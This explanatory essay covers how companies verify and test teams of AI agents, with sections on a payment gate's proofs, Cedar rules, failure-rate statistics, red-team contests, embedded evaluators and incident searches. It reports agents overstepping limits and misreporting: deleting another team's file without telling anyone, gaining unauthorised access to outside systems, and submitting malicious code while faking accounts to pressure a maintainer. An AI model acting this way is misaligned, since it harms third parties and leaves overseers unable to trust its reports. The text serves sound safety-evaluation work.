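Measurement is also difficult because testers need to know the right answer. Cuadron and colleagues checked the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench and found that some of the benchmark's reference solutions broke its own policies. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. In one task, the customer wanted neither, yet the reference solution issued a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

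### What a change makes uncertain

Since the proof about the gate does not mention the models, it survives a model update. Other results may not:

| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiating agent gets a new model | All proofs about the gate | Failure rates for this agent and for the whole team, because the other agents now receive different messages |
| The bank updates its payment tool | The proof that the gate's code follows its rule | What each field means, and every test that involves a payment |
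| The first agent gets a browser | The rule for payments that go through the gate | Whether the team now has another way to pay |
| Another manager may approve orders | The proof that each token pays only once | Who can obtain a token, and how often the new manager notices false invoices |

An update to the payment tool can do the most damage without anyone noticing. Suppose the tool took amounts in pence, so the gate's £1,000 limit was stored as 100,000, and an update switches the tool to pounds. The gate's code is unchanged and its proof is still valid, but the gate now lets the agents spend £100,000 without approval. The proof cannot reveal the error because it covers only the numbers, and their unit was part of the world model, but one small test payment would.

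Testing after a model update takes more work than checking the gate, because the company has to rerun whole purchases. A new negotiating model might, for instance, write longer messages that push the approval rules out of the payment agent's context, and testing the negotiating agent alone would not show this.

### What companies verify

Companies do verify gates of this kind. Amazon's Cedar is an open-source language for rules about who may do what, such as "the payment agent may pay up to £1,000". Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids the request overrides any that permit it. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of the program that applies these rules and used Lean to prove that the model has properties like these. They rely on extensive random testing, rather than proof, to check that the production code gives the same answers as the model. *How We Built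 Cedar* (2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs and random testing exposed another 21.

Cedar has no loops, which makes questions about a set of rules decidable. For example, a solver can determine whether a new version of the rules permits any request that the old version refused, and the answer covers all possible requests.

In December 2025, Amazon announced that its AgentCore service would check agents' tool calls against Cedar rules. A gateway outside the agent performs the check, so the model cannot override it. But Cedar evaluates each request using only the information supplied with it. To enforce the monthly limit, the company would need another program to keep the running total and supply it correctly.

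Cuadron and colleagues offer some evidence about which tool calls matter most to check. They compared agents' runs on τ-bench with successful runs, separating steps that change something, such as issuing a refund, from steps that only look something up. Changes made up 14–18% of all steps, but each surplus or missing change lowered the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and the task. Each surplus or missing look-up lowered the odds by at most 19%.

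Part of this difference comes from the benchmark's design, which judges success largely by the final state of the database. A look-up doesn't change the database, but in real use it can expose the agent to a hostile document. Cuadron and colleagues propose that a person confirm each change, which would interrupt the user in about one turn in six. They tested this with simulated users, so the results do not show whether a busy manager would read the requests.

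Another approach, information-flow control, tracks where data comes from. It can stop untrusted text from deciding where money goes, even when the payment itself looks normal. Most published work on agents is still at the research stage. One such system, Multi-CaMeL, covers agents that pass work to each other. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that it stopped every attack in one benchmark but slightly reduced task success in another.

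Companies also rely on sandboxes, whose protection depends on how people set them up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A proof that the sandbox software worked correctly would not have prevented this, because correct software would still have applied the wrong settings.

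### Measured failure rates

Where no proof is available, developers and buyers can measure how often agents fail. Gray Swan's test for cheating, also called reward hacking, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest.

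These rates do not translate directly into a rate for a team. If each of three agents cheats in 0.8% of runs and they do so independently, at least one cheats in

1 − 0.992³ ≈ 2.4%

of purchases. With a rate of 8.0% each, the result is 22%. But agents built on the same model may well fail on the same inputs, which would make failures coincide, and one agent's error may cause another's. A company has to test the team together to find out.

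Ruling out rare failures also requires very large tests. Suppose the company runs n independent test purchases and none goes wrong. If the failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. That is the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean purchases, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 failures a year if the company makes 100,000 purchases. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and the company would have to repeat them after each model update.

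Differences between attackers make the figures still harder to interpret. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, anyone who made that many would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some participants presumably made only a few attempts, but skill probably mattered too, and if so, skilled attackers succeed more often than the average suggests. Success rates per attempt also varied by model, from 0.3% to 11.4%.

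The gate's proof does not depend on the attacker's skill, so it makes sense to use proofs for the losses that matter most and measured rates for failures the company can tolerate occasionally.

### Assessors inside the developers

Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer manages it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The most serious risks may also arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before outsiders can test it.

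Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside assessors for this reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

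OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The work covers training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

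METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is an early example of what such access produces, though it concerns the speed of AI development, not the safety of particular agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

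Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the removal makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for the full report in confidence.

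Readers of such a report have to trust the assessor, whereas they could check a formal proof themselves. They would be less able to do so if the developer kept the verified program secret, as most leading AI companies do with their models' weights.

Embedded assessors also study the developer rather than its customers, so METR's staff at Anthropic would not discover that a furniture buyer's payment agent had a company card saved in its browser. The buyer has to check its own deployment or pay someone to do it.

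### Learning from incidents

Incidents can reveal what a world model left out. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on a security exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. A proof whose world model contained only the simulated network would not have covered the maintainer.

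Logs can show that an agent broke a ban, but a search that finds no violation may have missed one. After the incidents with the misconfigured internet access, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found a fourth in some transcripts with internet access that the search had left out. The next search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but it relies on the first scan's criteria and on a reviewer from the same family of models as those under investigation.

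Public reports about agents in everyday use are plentiful but unverified. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the complaints by type and severity, classing 622 (17%) as destructive actions and 237 (7%) as unauthorised access. Across all types, it rated 121 (3%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A company can use the collection to find failures to test for, but not to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint.
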